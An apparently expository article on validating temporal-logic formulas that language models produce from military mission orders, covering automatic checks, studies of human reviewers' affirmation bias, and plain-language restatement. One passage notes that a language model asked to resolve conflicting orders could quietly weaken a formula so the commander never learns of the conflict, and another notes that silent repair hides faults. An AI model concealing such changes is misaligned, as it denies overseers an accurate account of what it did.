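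An order that passes this check can still lead to a plan that breaks a rule. For example, the harbour order is compatible with a standing rule of G ¬v, but it also allows the vehicle into the village after the convoy has left. *Extracting Unsatisfiable Cores for LTL via Temporal Resolution* (2012) gives a stronger test, in which a formula guarantees a rule if no trace satisfies both the formula and the rule's negation. If the formula fails this test, the planner needs the rule as an extra clause. RoboGuard, one of the systems described in *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), uses a language model to turn general safety rules into temporal logic, then builds a controller that reconciles them with the robot's plan.

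LTLGUARD, the translator for small language models, applies the conflict check to whole sets of requirements. Andresel and colleagues tried it on three: every request must be granted, requests will not be granted, and some request will be made. The translation was

G(request → F granted) ∧ G ¬granted ∧ F request,

and a solver called BLACK found that no trace satisfies it. The third requirement is essential, because a trace with no requests satisfies the other two.

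The researchers then reworded the second requirement in five ways. Two of the rewordings were mistranslated as G ¬request, which contradicted F request, so the check exposed the error. Two others produced correct formulas, but one configuration of the tool joined the formulas with "or" instead of "and". A trace then has to satisfy only one of them, so the check doesn't detect the conflict. The experiment is too small to give a detection rate.

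LTLGUARD sends the core back to the language model, which tries to resolve the conflict. This helps when a translation error caused it. If the orders themselves conflict, the model could remove the contradiction by weakening one of the formulas, and the commander would never learn that the orders conflicted.

### Vacuity

The order "Report any launcher you see" translates to G(l → F r), where l means that a launcher is in view and r means that the vehicle sends a report. If the map contains no launchers, every plan satisfies this formula, including one in which the radio stays off. Kupferman and Vardi's *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* points out that most model checkers give a counterexample when a check fails but no comparable evidence when it succeeds. The operator therefore sees only that the plan has passed.

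A plan satisfies a formula vacuously when the formula holds only because the situation it governs never arises. Let M be the model of a plan. A part ψ of a formula φ does not affect φ in M if replacing ψ with any other formula leaves the verdict unchanged. More generally, then, *LASA* (2025), a paper on verifying chip designs, defines M as satisfying φ vacuously if M satisfies φ and some part of φ does not affect φ in M.

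Nobody can try every replacement, but if a part occurs only once, one replacement is enough:

1. Choose a part of the formula, such as r.
2. Replace it with "true" or "false", whichever makes the whole formula harder to satisfy. For r this is "false", which gives G(l → F false), or simply G ¬l.
3. Run the model checker again. If the plan still passes, it would pass with anything in place of r.

The plan still passes on the map without launchers. Purandare and Somenzi's *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* similarly describes a property as vacuous if it could be strengthened and still pass.

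A correct formula can pass vacuously. G(l → F r) is a correct translation, and there may be no launchers to report. But a vacuous pass does not show whether the vehicle would report one. To find out, the operator can place a launcher beside the route on the map and check again.

The mistranslation G(l ∧ F r), with "and" in place of "if–then", requires a launcher to be in view at every step, so on the empty map every plan fails at step 0. The correct formula passes there with a warning. Another mistranslation, G(r → F l), requires a launcher to appear after every report. If there are no launchers and no reports, this formula also passes vacuously, and the operator can't tell from the warning whether the translator wrote it or the correct formula.

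Part of a formula can have no effect on which plans satisfy it. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) calls this inherent vacuity and describes it as a common result of errors. Suppose a translator wrote (¬v W c) ∧ G ¬v for the village rule. The permanent ban, G ¬v, makes the temporary one redundant, so the convoy's departure changes nothing. Dokhanchi and colleagues look for redundant clauses and ineffective parts before testing any system. From such a finding, the operator would see that the formula never lifts the ban.

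Vacuity checks are now standard in commercial model checkers, according to *Bounded Loops* (2026). Beer and colleagues, quoted in *Extracting Unsatisfiable Cores*, report that in their experience about 20% of formulas passed trivially in the first checks of a new hardware design, and that a trivial pass always pointed to a real problem. Mission orders will probably produce more harmless warnings, because they often cover events that may never happen.

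Vacuity checks don't replace the validity check. If the translator maps both "see a launcher" and "report a launcher" to the same detection signal, the formula becomes G(l → F l), which is always true because "eventually" includes the present step. Rozier and Vardi note that vacuity checks miss such formulas.

### Realisability

A formula is realisable if the vehicle has a strategy that satisfies it whatever the surroundings do. Some satisfiable formulas are not realisable, because satisfying them depends on events the vehicle does not control. One example is ¬v U c, since the vehicle cannot make the convoy leave.

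Software tests this as a game between the vehicle and an opponent. The vehicle controls its position, and therefore h, a and v, while the opponent controls c. Both move at each step, and the vehicle wins if the finished trace satisfies the formula. The opponent can win under ¬v U c by keeping the convoy where it is, but under ¬v W c the vehicle can always win by staying out of the village. The robot-repair tool in *INPROVF* (2025) turns the opponent's winning strategy, called a counterstrategy, into short plain-language feedback. For the harbour order, the feedback could be "the convoy may never leave".

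The result depends on what the model allows the surroundings to do. If the harbour gate may stay locked, the vehicle cannot guarantee F h, and no reading of the order is realisable. Engineers therefore add assumptions, for instance that a locked gate eventually opens. But a controller has to reach its goals only if the assumptions hold, so it can satisfy the specification by making an assumption fail, as *Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) explains. Suppose an engineer makes ¬v U c realisable by assuming that the convoy will leave, but the convoy won't move while the vehicle is in the harbour. The vehicle can then satisfy the specification by waiting in the harbour for ever, without visiting the airfield.

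Conner and colleagues built controllers for a coffee machine, a river-crossing puzzle, a simulated household robot and a quadcopter. With one formulation of the assumption that failed actions eventually succeed, some specifications were realisable but produced controllers that got stuck in loops and could never reach the goal. Their software now checks each controller it builds and rejects any that contains such a loop.

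A vehicle's speed and the obstacles around it also limit which orders it can carry out. Choi, Pant and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming*, check orders written in signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL with time limits and measured quantities. Their software splits the formula into clauses and computes the starting positions from which the vehicle can satisfy each one in time. If the actual starting position doesn't work for some clause, the software rejects the mission and names that clause. In one test, a school bus had to reach three stops between 8:30 and 9:00, but a road zone closed until 9:00 cut off one of them. The software rejected the mission, while ChatGPT-4o judged it feasible and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 gave no definite answer.

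The software checks clauses separately, so it can miss a conflict between two clauses that are each feasible alone. Splitting the formula can also create such a conflict. One splitting rule replaces "p until q" with the stricter "always p, and eventually q". Applied to ¬a U h, this gives G ¬a ∧ F h, which bans the airfield for the whole mission, while another clause, F a, requires a visit to it. Each clause could pass, but a planner working from the split formula would find no route.

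### What the checks miss

| Check | What the software looks for | Result for the nine readings of the harbour order |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | A trace that satisfies D ∧ φ | All pass |
| Validity | A trace that satisfies D ∧ ¬φ | All pass |
| Conflict | A trace that satisfies D ∧ φ ∧ R | Depends on the standing rules |
| Vacuity | A part that makes no difference to the planned route | On the route base, harbour, airfield, base, a warning about c for the three readings with ¬v W c |
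| Realisability | A strategy that works whatever the convoy does | The three readings with ¬v U c fail |

The formula F h ∧ F a ∧ (¬v W c) allows the searches in the wrong order, but the automatic checks don't catch this. If the planned route is base, airfield, harbour, base, the vacuity check produces a warning about the wrong clause. Replacing c with "false" turns ¬v W c into G ¬v, and the route still passes, so the operator gets a warning about the convoy. Replacing h or a with "false" makes the route fail, so the operator gets no warning about the searches.

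The checks would miss any over-permissive formula that still restricts something. Since the correct formula φ* implies the faulty φ, a trace that satisfies φ* and the standing rules also satisfies φ and the rules, and a strategy that guarantees φ* also guarantees φ. A purely over-permissive formula therefore can't fail the satisfiability, conflict or realisability check unless the correct formula fails too, and the validity check catches it only if it permits everything. A conflict check can even reject the correct formula and pass the wrong one. For example, a standing rule to visit airfields before harbours would contradict φ* but not φ. In general, these checks can't detect a sensible formula that this commander did not mean, because they only find formulas that nobody could have meant.

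*NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) measures how many translation errors such checks catch. Its tool uses a small language model to turn a requirement into a restricted form of English, which a parser converts into LTL. The tool then rejects contradictions and formulas that impose no constraint. A repair program tries to fix the rejected formulas, and if it fails, the tool returns nothing.

On requirements from thirteen fields, including aerospace and robotics, 27.8% of the translations were equivalent to the reference formula. Of the incorrect translations, 8.7% were malformed, 12.3% were contradictions and 7.4% imposed no constraint. The other 71.6% passed the checks. The paper gives two slightly inconsistent sets of pass rates, but in both, only about a third of the formulas that passed were equivalent to the reference. Quansah and Bonnah examined 100 of the undetected errors by hand.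 In 41, an operator applied to the wrong part of the formula, and in 28 the model had confused similar operators, such as U and W.

The checks also helped to train the translator. Quansah and Bonnah rewarded the model for formulas that passed and penalised those that needed repair. Without this training, only 18.2% of translations were equivalent to the reference. The repair program raised the share from 24.1% to 27.8%, but only 18.4% of the repaired formulas were equivalent, compared with 29.1% of those that needed no repair. A tool that repairs formulas should tell the operator which ones it has changed, because repair removes the fault that would have warned the operator.

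## How well people judge a specification by reading it

A formula that passes the automatic checks makes sense, but only someone who knows what the commander wants can tell whether it is the right one. The simplest approach is to show that person the formula and ask. People did poorly at this in two experiments at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which does research for the US Department of Defense. The experiments tested an assumption many researchers make, that people can judge a temporal formula by reading it because every symbol has an exact meaning.

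### An untested claim

Before running the earlier experiment, Siu, Leahy and Mann (*STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, 2023) reviewed how other researchers had supported the claim that people can interpret formal specifications. They searched a database for papers from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned temporal logic together with "interpretable", "explainable" or "transparency". Of the 38 results, 25 made the claim. Three of the 25 cited social-science research to support it, but none used that research in its method. None of the 25 had anyone other than its authors interpret the formulas it produced.

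One of the simpler formulas that Siu and colleagues quote from this literature has the form (φ₁ ∧ φ₂) ∨ (¬φ₁ ∧ φ₃). Here φ₁ means that z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491, and φ₂ and φ₃ are similar conditions. The formula is precise, but a reader still has to work out which behaviours it allows.

Explainable AI, which tries to make the decisions of AI systems understandable, has the same problem. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), also at Lincoln Laboratory, report that only 128 of the 18,254 papers they found on the subject, or 0.7%, tested the explanations on people. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers examined only the 253 papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned testing with people and counted the rest as untested. They cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading AI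 conferences, which found that one in five had evaluated its method with users.

### The capture-the-flag experiment

Siu and colleagues recruited 62 adults, some from a pool of volunteers from the general public and others from research groups that work on formal methods. Each participant judged 30 cases, which the software picked at random from a set of 60. A case showed the map of a capture-the-flag game and a specification in signal temporal logic (STL) for the blue team's movements. Blue wins by reaching a flag and bringing it home while avoiding the red players, who never move. Participants chose one of three answers:

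- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins.
- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because it allows a plan that loses.

A specification is "valid" if some plan satisfies it and Mod(φ) ⊆ Acc, where Acc is the set of winning plays. An operator has to judge the same thing about a mission formula, except that the game's definition permits most over-restriction. A specification that allows only one winning play still counts as valid.

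Participants saw the specifications in three formats: the raw formula, English text with one condition per line and indentation to show nesting, and a decision tree. Beforehand, they learned the rules of the game and the notation, and answered practice questions with feedback. They earned $5 for finishing and about 67 cents for each correct answer, with a $25 bonus for the highest score.

The average score was 13.6 out of 30, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The format made no significant difference, although participants said afterwards that they preferred the text. Nor did the length of a specification or the depth of its nesting, but all the specifications were fairly short, with 17 to 49 symbols. Siu told MIT News (2023) that none was longer than the equivalent of a paragraph.

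Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time, without reading anything, would give an expected score of 15 out of 30. The participants' average was slightly lower than that, though it was higher than the score of about 10 expected from picking one of the three answers at random.

### Affirmation bias

The average combines very different results for valid and invalid specifications. Participants were right significantly more often than wrong when a specification was valid, but wrong significantly more often than right when it allowed blue to lose, and the second effect was larger. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias, a tendency to judge a specification valid whether or not it is.

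The bias does the most harm with over-permissive formulas. The automatic checks rarely catch them, so a human reviewer is there mainly to find them, but participants tended to approve them.

Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have taken a shortcut by looking for one winning plan instead of considering all the plans the specification allowed. An operator could do the same with the faulty harbour formula, F h ∧ F a ∧ (¬v W c), by picturing only the mission the commander wants, with the harbour first, then the airfield, and no visit to the village. Each part of the formula is true of that mission, so the operator approves it. This check shows only that Mod(φ) and Acc have a trace in common. To find the error, the operator has to look for a plan that satisfies the formula but disobeys the order, such as one that visits the airfield before the harbour.

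The shortcut explains why people would do well on valid specifications and badly on those that allow a loss. It should also help them with specifications that no plan can satisfy, since they would look for a winning plan and fail to find one. Siu and colleagues don't report a significant tendency towards right answers in those cases, so the shortcut may be only part of the explanation. They also cite older psychological research showing that people take longer to process negative information than positive, and tend to avoid the extra effort.

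Data from *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022), a catalogue of common misunderstandings of LTL, show a similar pattern. In part of that study, students and researchers who knew LTL decided whether a single trace satisfied a formula. They scored higher than the capture-the-flag players, but their task was easier than judging every trace that a formula allows. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers and found that participants were right significantly more often than wrong in every group of questions but one. The exception was a group in which the trace did not satisfy the formula.

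### The same bias among programmers

The closest later study, *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), is about computer programs. In it, 86 Python programmers read short functions, each with a description of what it should do and an assertion written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code that tests whether the function's result is acceptable. The programmers judged whether each assertion was correct. They recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

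One function returns the items that two lists have in common, without repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right result is [1], but an incorrect assertion requires [1, 1]. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion recognised it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it.

This study counted an assertion as incorrect if it rejected a result it should accept, so the errors the programmers missed were over-restrictive. The capture-the-flag players had missed over-permissive errors. People therefore seem to approve faulty specifications of both kinds. The programmers also rated how completely each assertion described what its function should do. For the correct assertions, these ratings correlated only weakly (0.18) with the number of bugs the assertion could catch.

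Programmers who caught an incorrect assertion spent an average of 123 seconds on it, while those who accepted it spent 97. In a follow-up, ten more programmers explained their thinking aloud. They often worked through an example that the assertion got wrong, but usually to confirm a suspicion they already had. If an assertion looked right, they had less reason to search for such an example.

The programmers approved 74% of correct assertions and 51% of incorrect ones. If operators judge mission formulas equally well, and half of the formulas they see are correct, an approval raises the chance that a formula is correct from 50% to about 59%. If instead 90% of the formulas are correct to begin with, an approval raises the chance to about 93%. A record that somebody read and approved a formula is therefore weak evidence that it is right.

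### Expertise and confidence

Knowledge of formal methods helped only a little in the capture-the-flag experiment. The correlation between self-rated familiarity and score was 0.28, and scores varied widely even among the 13 participants who rated themselves familiar with the field. These 13 were very confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. The other 49 were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful. A commander can therefore learn little from how certain an expert is about a formula, although 13 people is a small group to generalise from.

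Formal-methods experts rarely practise this kind of checking, because they usually write specifications or build tools that learn them. Siu and colleagues suggest that experience of breaking rules may be more useful than experience of constructing them. They also cite earlier research by Rick Vinter on Z, a formal language for describing software, which found that computer scientists trained in Z often reasoned about its statements as if they were ordinary English. Short courses helped them read the notation but not interpret it correctly, and years of experience best predicted accuracy. In the programming study, by contrast, neither general experience nor experience of writing assertions predicted accuracy.

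Careful expert review can do better. *AuXSpec* (2026) presents a benchmark of formal specifications for programs. One of its authors, experienced with the proof checker Lean, reviewed all 300 test problems by asking a fixed question about each component. The review caught 12 of the 14 specification errors now known in those problems. For nine of those, a runnable version of the specification had already been proved to agree with the formal statement, but both were wrong in the same way.

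This result may overstate how well the review worked, because it leaves out any errors that both the reviewer and the proofs missed. The reviewer also had a written description of each problem to compare with the formal statement, and had helped create the benchmark. An operator has only the order to check a formula against, and perhaps a few minutes to do it.

### Making people construct examples

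People may approve specifications because they don't explore what the rules allow, so Hurley and colleagues tested whether making them explore would help. Their study had 55 participants and used a simpler game. The blue player wins by reaching a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player, and the red players again stand still. Each participant judged ten specifications as valid or invalid. The specifications were written in STL, with words such as ALWAYS and EVENTUALLY in place of symbols.

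The researchers compared three groups. The control group answered without drawing anything, and the other two drew paths on the map first. Participants in those two groups had to draw three paths that satisfied the specification and won before calling it valid, but only one that satisfied it and lost before calling it invalid. Software checked each path one of these groups drew and rejected any that broke the specification, while the other group got no feedback.

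| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Drew paths, no feedback | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths, with feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65% ± 15%. All three groups did significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing, but they did not differ significantly from one another. Drawing paths roughly doubled the time taken, with no clear benefit.

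The experiment rules out a dramatic improvement from feedback, but the groups were small enough that a modest, useful gain is still possible. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the feedback group and the control group, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from about −6 to +16 percentage points.

The rule for calling a specification valid has a weakness, as an invented example in the style of the game shows. Suppose the blue player starts at column 1, row 2, the goal is at column 8, row 2, and a red player stands between them at column 5, row 2. The specification is

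F[0,30](x = 8 ∧ y = 2) ∧ G[0,30](x ≤ 3 ∨ x ≥ 6 ∨ y ≥ 4),

where x is the column and y the row. In words, the player must reach the goal within 30 steps and, while in column 4 or 5, must stay in row 4 or above. Most people would draw a path up to row 4, along to column 8 and down to the goal. It takes 11 moves and wins. But the player may also come down in column 6, right beside the red player. That path takes 11 moves too, satisfies the specification and loses. The specification should say x ≥ 7. A participant could draw three different winning paths, get each one past the software and still approve the faulty specification.

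Something like this probably happened in the experiment. When a specification was invalid, participants who answered wrongly drew paths that satisfied it more often than those who answered correctly did. The participants who answered wrongly had understood the rules well enough to follow them, but had drawn only winning paths. Some participants who correctly answered "invalid" had drawn a path that broke the specification, which is not evidence of whether the specification is valid. In the group without feedback, 34% of all paths broke the specification.

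One participant found a better method, which was to imagine that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. If the rules made that impossible, the participant then checked whether the robot could fail to reach the goal in time. An operator can read a mission formula the same way, by looking for ways a vehicle could disobey the commander while still obeying the formula.

The affirmation bias did not clearly recur in this experiment. Whether a specification was valid had no significant effect on how often participants judged it correctly. Familiarity with formal methods had no significant effect either, but only seven participants rated themselves familiar. Confidence was again a poor predictor of accuracy, and did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers in any group.

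### Why 45% and 65% aren't comparable

Correcting for guessing removes most of the apparent improvement in people's performance on the task between 2023 and 2024.

| | Siu and colleagues | Hurley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 3 | 2 |
| Average accuracy | 45% | 65% |
| Expected from random guessing | 33% | 50% |
| Points above guessing | 12 | 15 |
| Symbols in a specification | 17–49 | 43–97 |

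A common correction for guessing assumes that people either know the answer or choose one at random. If p is the accuracy and g the chance of guessing correctly, the share of answers that people knew is (p − g)/(1 − g). This gives 18% for the earlier experiment and 30% for the later one. These figures are only rough, because the affirmation bias makes people's guesses non-random.

Even the corrected figures measure different things. In the earlier experiment, participants who correctly called a specification invalid but gave the wrong reason scored nothing, whereas in the later one the answer "invalid" was enough. The experiments also used different games and specifications. Hurley and colleagues excluded eight people who had given up, such as control-group participants who spent less than a minute per question. That probably raised the average, and tired or hurried operators may behave more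 like the people who were excluded. But participants in the feedback group could ask to skip the drawing after three failed attempts and guess, and the researchers marked those guesses wrong even when they were right.

### How far the results apply to missions

Neither experiment measures how well military operators check mission formulas. The participants were new to the task, and most knew little about formal methods. They also had no experience with the system from which to estimate how often its specifications were wrong. A mistake cost them at most a dollar or two, apart from any bonus, while an operator who approves a bad formula may lose a vehicle or their career. Higher stakes might make people more careful, but nobody has tested this with mission formulas.

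The games also made the task easier because the experimenters supplied the intent, which was to win, and every participant knew what winning meant. Hurley and colleagues acknowledge that software could have checked the answers, since somebody had already written the rules for winning as code. They chose such a simple intent because they needed to know which answers were right, and they argue that people who struggle with it will probably struggle more with vaguer intents.

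Mission formulas may be easier to read in other respects. The harbour formula is shorter than the specifications in the later experiment, and its propositions stand for familiar places instead of map coordinates. But Vinter found that when formal statements referred to real-world things, people tended to rely on what they knew about those things instead of on the logic. An operator who knows that the harbour comes first may read that order into F h ∧ F a. The later experiment left out the operator U, so its results can't show how people handle "until".

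People without training in logic did better at a different task in *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025). They used a structured interface to build LTL queries about an AI agent's behaviour, and they could identify the query that matched a description. Some had trouble with the part of a query that constrained the agent's behaviour. The result suggests that a better interface can help people understand temporal logic, but it doesn't show that they can validate a specification, which is harder because they have to make sure the formula rules out every bad behaviour.

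### Proposed improvements

Siu told MIT News that the results were no reason to abandon formal specifications, but that researchers need to do much more work on how to present them and how people use them. In their paper, Siu and his colleagues suggest showing people several specifications and asking which one is right, so that they can't simply say yes. For the harbour order, the operator could compare the faulty formula with one that also contains ¬a U h, and the difference would draw attention to the sequence of the searches. This works only if the correct formula is among the choices. The team also suggests showing examples of the behaviour a specification allows, and rewriting specifications in equivalent but clearer forms.

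Both teams propose training people to look for cases in which a plan follows the rules but defeats their purpose. Auditors, lawyers and compliance officers do this professionally, and Hurley and colleagues suggest testing whether they are better at it than formal-methods experts. *Tempus fugit* (2026) addresses the more basic skill of reading the notation, with a browser game in which players must understand temporal formulas to cast spells. However, the Lincoln Laboratory results suggest that being able to read formulas is not enough to validate them.

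Hurley and colleagues also suggest that software could find the awkward cases and show them to the operator. STL can measure how close a behaviour comes to breaking a rule. If a vehicle must stay at least 100 metres from the village, a route that passes at 101 metres has a margin of one metre. The software could look for varied routes with small margins, and the operator would decide whether each one was acceptable. This could expose a distance or deadline that is slightly wrong. It is less suited to finding a missing clause, because a clause that isn't in the formula has no margin to measure. A route that visits the airfield before the harbour comes no closer to breaking the faulty harbour formula than a route in the right order.

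Researchers are building such aids faster than they test them on people. *Augmenting, Not Replacing* (Halili, Spoletini and Grubb, 2025) reports a classroom study of machine-written explanations of LTL formulas. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), a person labels traces and answers plain-language questions so that software can work out the intended formula, but the paper leaves a study with human users to future work.

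## Restating the formula in plain language for the operator

An operator who can't judge a formula may still be able to check it through back-translation, in which software restates the generated formula in plain language and the operator compares the restatement with the order. If the order reads "the harbour, then the airfield" and the restatement reads "both places, in either order", the operator can see that the required sequence is missing.

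Translating a specification into English doesn't by itself make it easy to judge. Participants in the capture-the-flag experiment did no better with English text than with raw formulas. A restatement helps only if it describes the formula accurately and the operator understands it to mean what the formula means.

### Fixed templates

The simplest method uses a set phrase for each operator. Software first breaks the formula into a syntax tree, which shows what each operator applies to. In F h ∧ F a, the "and" is at the top, the two Fs are below it, and h and a are at the bottom. The software then works upwards:

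1. It replaces h and a with stock phrases, "search the harbour" and "search the airfield".
2. It puts "at some point" in front of each phrase, because each is under an F.
3. It joins the two results with "and".

This gives "at some point search the harbour, and at some point search the airfield". The sentence is stiff, but it follows the formula's structure and adds nothing. It has no equivalent of the commander's "then", so the operator may notice the missing clause.

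Quansah and Bonnah give English templates for all the usual operators. G becomes "always", F "eventually", X "in the next state", U "until" and W "weakly until". Their software can also parse the resulting sentences back into formulas. They translated 15 million formulas into English and back, and every result was logically equivalent to the original.

The round trip works only if the sentence shows where each part begins and ends. The published templates contain no brackets. If we apply them literally, F h ∧ F a and F(h ∧ F a) both become "eventually, h and eventually, a", so an operator can't tell them apart, even though only F(h ∧ F a) requires a visit to the airfield after the harbour. The software evidently keeps the brackets, since one of its repair steps inserts missing ones. Putting each condition on its own line, with nested conditions indented, would show the same grouping as brackets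 and be easier to read.

The stock phrase for each proposition needs as much care as the templates. "Search the harbour" overstates what h records. A safer phrase describes how the vehicle decides that the proposition is true, such as "be inside the harbour boundary" for h or "the tracker on the lead truck is outside the village" for c. An operator who reads about the lead truck may ask where the other trucks are.

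### Fluent restatements

A language model can write a sentence that is more natural and easier to read than the template. Given F h ∧ F a, it may write "search the harbour and then the airfield". This matches what the commander ordered, but the formula doesn't specify a sequence, so the operator may approve the sentence and the vehicle may still go to the airfield first. The model has added the sequence people usually mean when they mention two places in a row, which is helpful in conversation but here hides the error.

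In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) had three language models paraphrase template sentences for a benchmark, with instructions to preserve the exact logical meaning and not to add or remove conditions. The researchers then inspected every paraphrase from which none of their translators had recovered the right formula. They rewrote 29.3% of the paraphrases, which raised the translators' average success rate by 9 to 11 percentage points, so many of the originals were probably unclear or wrong. The share of faulty paraphrases is likely to be lower for a short mission order, because the benchmark's formulas are random combinations of operators, some of them very long.

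In the same team's robot control software, the operator sees a template sentence together with a language model's explanation of it. Only the template sentence counts for approval. This is sensible, but an operator who finds the template hard to understand may read only the explanation. Bayat and colleagues leave the effect of human validation to future work.

A fluent translation can still be wrong, as an older system shows. Cherukuri, Ferrari and Spoletini, in *Towards Explainable Formal Methods*, trained a small neural network to turn LTL into English. For (c U q) ∧ (o U q), it produced a well-formed sentence that covered only the first half. For (c ∧ q) U o, it replaced o with a variable u that wasn't in the formula. The sentence with the wrong variable still scored 94% on BLEU, a standard measure of how closely a machine translation's wording matches a reference. One wrong letter barely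 affects such a score, but in a mission formula it could send the vehicle to the wrong place.

### Errors that the translator and the restater share

The danger is greater when the model writing the restatement can see the original order. If a model ignored the formula and just reworded the order, its restatements would always match what the commander asked for, and the operator would approve every formula, right or wrong. A real model does read the formula, but when the formula is odd or hard to follow, the model can easily use the order to make sense of it.

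The operator catches a wrong formula only if the restatement reveals the fault and the operator notices it. If restatements reveal half of the faults and operators notice 80% of those, the check catches 40%. Even an operator who noticed every revealed fault would catch only half. Hiding the commander's order from the model that writes the restatement is an easy way to raise that limit.

In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave each model the requirement and asked for a formula and an explanation in the same answer. Such an explanation can expose a misread requirement because it shows how the model interpreted the text. It is much weaker evidence of what the formula requires, because a model that interpreted the requirement correctly but made an error in the formula may well explain the correct formula instead of the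 one it wrote.

Hiding the commander's order from the restater doesn't remove habits the restater shares with the translator. Suppose the translator turns "until the convoy has left" into ¬v U c. The restater turns U back into "until", and the operator reads "stay out of the village until the convoy has left", which is almost exactly what the commander ordered. Yet every plan fails under this formula. Switching to another model may not help, since "until" is the obvious word for U. The templates of Quansah and Bonnah and those of Bayat and colleagues also use "until", so a faithful template can hide this error too.

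### Ambiguous words

The English word "until" doesn't settle whether the awaited event must happen, but U requires it. People carry the looser meaning over to the symbol. In one round of *Little Tricky Logic*, the most common mistake about traces was to read U as the weak until. Cherukuri and colleagues use a longer wording that removes the ambiguity. For ¬v U c, it would be roughly "there has to be a moment, now or later, when the convoy has left, and before that moment the vehicle has to stay out of the village". An operator who knows the convoy may stay would object to the opening words.

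The word "and" can mislead an operator by suggesting an order that the formula doesn't require. Gordon's *Linguistic Theories Coincide with Misformalization in Temporal Logic* gives the example "I got on my horse and I rode into the sunset". Listeners assume the rider mounted first, although "and" doesn't strictly mean that, and a speaker can cancel the assumption by adding "but not in that order". The template sentence about the harbour and the airfield invites the same assumption, especially from an operator who already has the right sequence in mind. Adding "in either order" to the template sentence prevents this misreading.

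Gordon re-examined the mistakes that participants in *Little Tricky Logic* made when translating English sentences into formulas. Known ways in which English adds unstated meaning could explain 12 of the researchers' 15 mistakes and 12 of the students' 25. Eighteen of these 24 mistakes confused something that happens once with something that happens every time. For example, "The door will open when you approach" can mean that it will open on one occasion or whenever you approach. Gordon classified the mistakes alone, and some may have been random slips. The participants were writing formulas rather than reading restatements, but a reader faces the same two meanings.

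For a mission, this matters most when a translator drops an "always". Without its G, the launcher rule G(l → F r) becomes l → F r, which applies only at the first step. If no launcher is in view at the base, every plan satisfies it. The template sentence would be "if a launcher is in view, then at some point send a report", which most people would read as a standing rule.

The prompt that Bayat and colleagues gave their translators includes a similar worked example, which pairs "if p holds, then from that point on q must always hold" (propositions renamed here) with the formula p → G q. Many readers would expect the rule to apply whenever p becomes true, but the formula applies only if p is true at the start. A template can avoid the confusion by adding "at the start of the mission" wherever no temporal operator sets the time.

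### Stating what the formula leaves open

If a restatement lists only what the vehicle must do, the operator has to notice that a requirement is missing. A contradiction is easier to spot. If the restatement also lists what the faulty formula allows, it will include "The vehicle may visit the airfield first", which directly contradicts the order.

Software can work out such statements without relying on a language model. To find out whether φ lets the vehicle reach the airfield before the harbour, it looks for a trace that satisfies D ∧ φ ∧ (¬h U a), where D states the known facts about the mission. If it finds one, it prints the sentence about visiting the airfield first. Replacing ¬h U a with G ¬c shows whether the mission can succeed if the convoy never leaves. For the six formulas that could translate "then" and "until", the additions might look like this:

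| Formula | Template sentence | Useful addition |
|---|---|---|
| F h ∧ F a | At some point be in the harbour, and at some point be at the airfield. | The vehicle may visit the airfield first. |
| F(h ∧ F a) | At some point be in the harbour and, from then on, at some point be at the airfield. | The vehicle may visit the airfield first, but must return there after the harbour. |
| F a ∧ (¬a U h) | At some point be at the airfield. Stay away from the airfield until in the harbour. | If the vehicle can't reach the harbour, it may not go to the airfield either. |
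| ¬v U c | Stay out of the village until the convoy has left. | The mission fails if the convoy never leaves. |
| ¬v W c | Stay out of the village weakly until the convoy has left. | The convoy may never leave. If so, the vehicle must stay out throughout. |
| G ¬v | Always stay out of the village. | The ban continues after the convoy has left. |

A requirement in Newcomb and Ochoa's test shows why permissions need this treatment. It allowed an operator to override an automatic control mode except during two conditions, called EMCON and HERO. GPT-5 mini translated it as

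G((automatic ∧ ¬EMCON ∧ ¬HERO) → X override_permitted).

This formula requires the system to permit an override when neither condition is active, but it doesn't forbid one when either is. The natural restatement, "override is permitted unless EMCON or HERO is active", sounds right because "unless" suggests the ban that the formula lacks. Adding the line "during EMCON or HERO, the system may also permit an override" would expose the error. Across six models, only 17% of translations of this requirement were correct.

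No restatement can list everything a formula leaves open. The harbour formula doesn't limit the vehicle's speed, its number of visits or its route home, and an operator with a few minutes won't read thirty lines of permissions. The restatement can sensibly start with the sequence of places named in the order and whether each awaited event has to happen, since translators often get these wrong. The software can generate questions only about the propositions it has, so the stock phrase for each proposition has to show what that proposition leaves out.

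### Translating the restatement again

Software can check a fluent restatement by translating it back into logic. A second translator, which isn't given the order or the original formula φ, turns the restatement into a formula φ₂. A solver then checks whether φ and φ₂ are equivalent and, if they aren't, returns a trace that satisfies only one of them.

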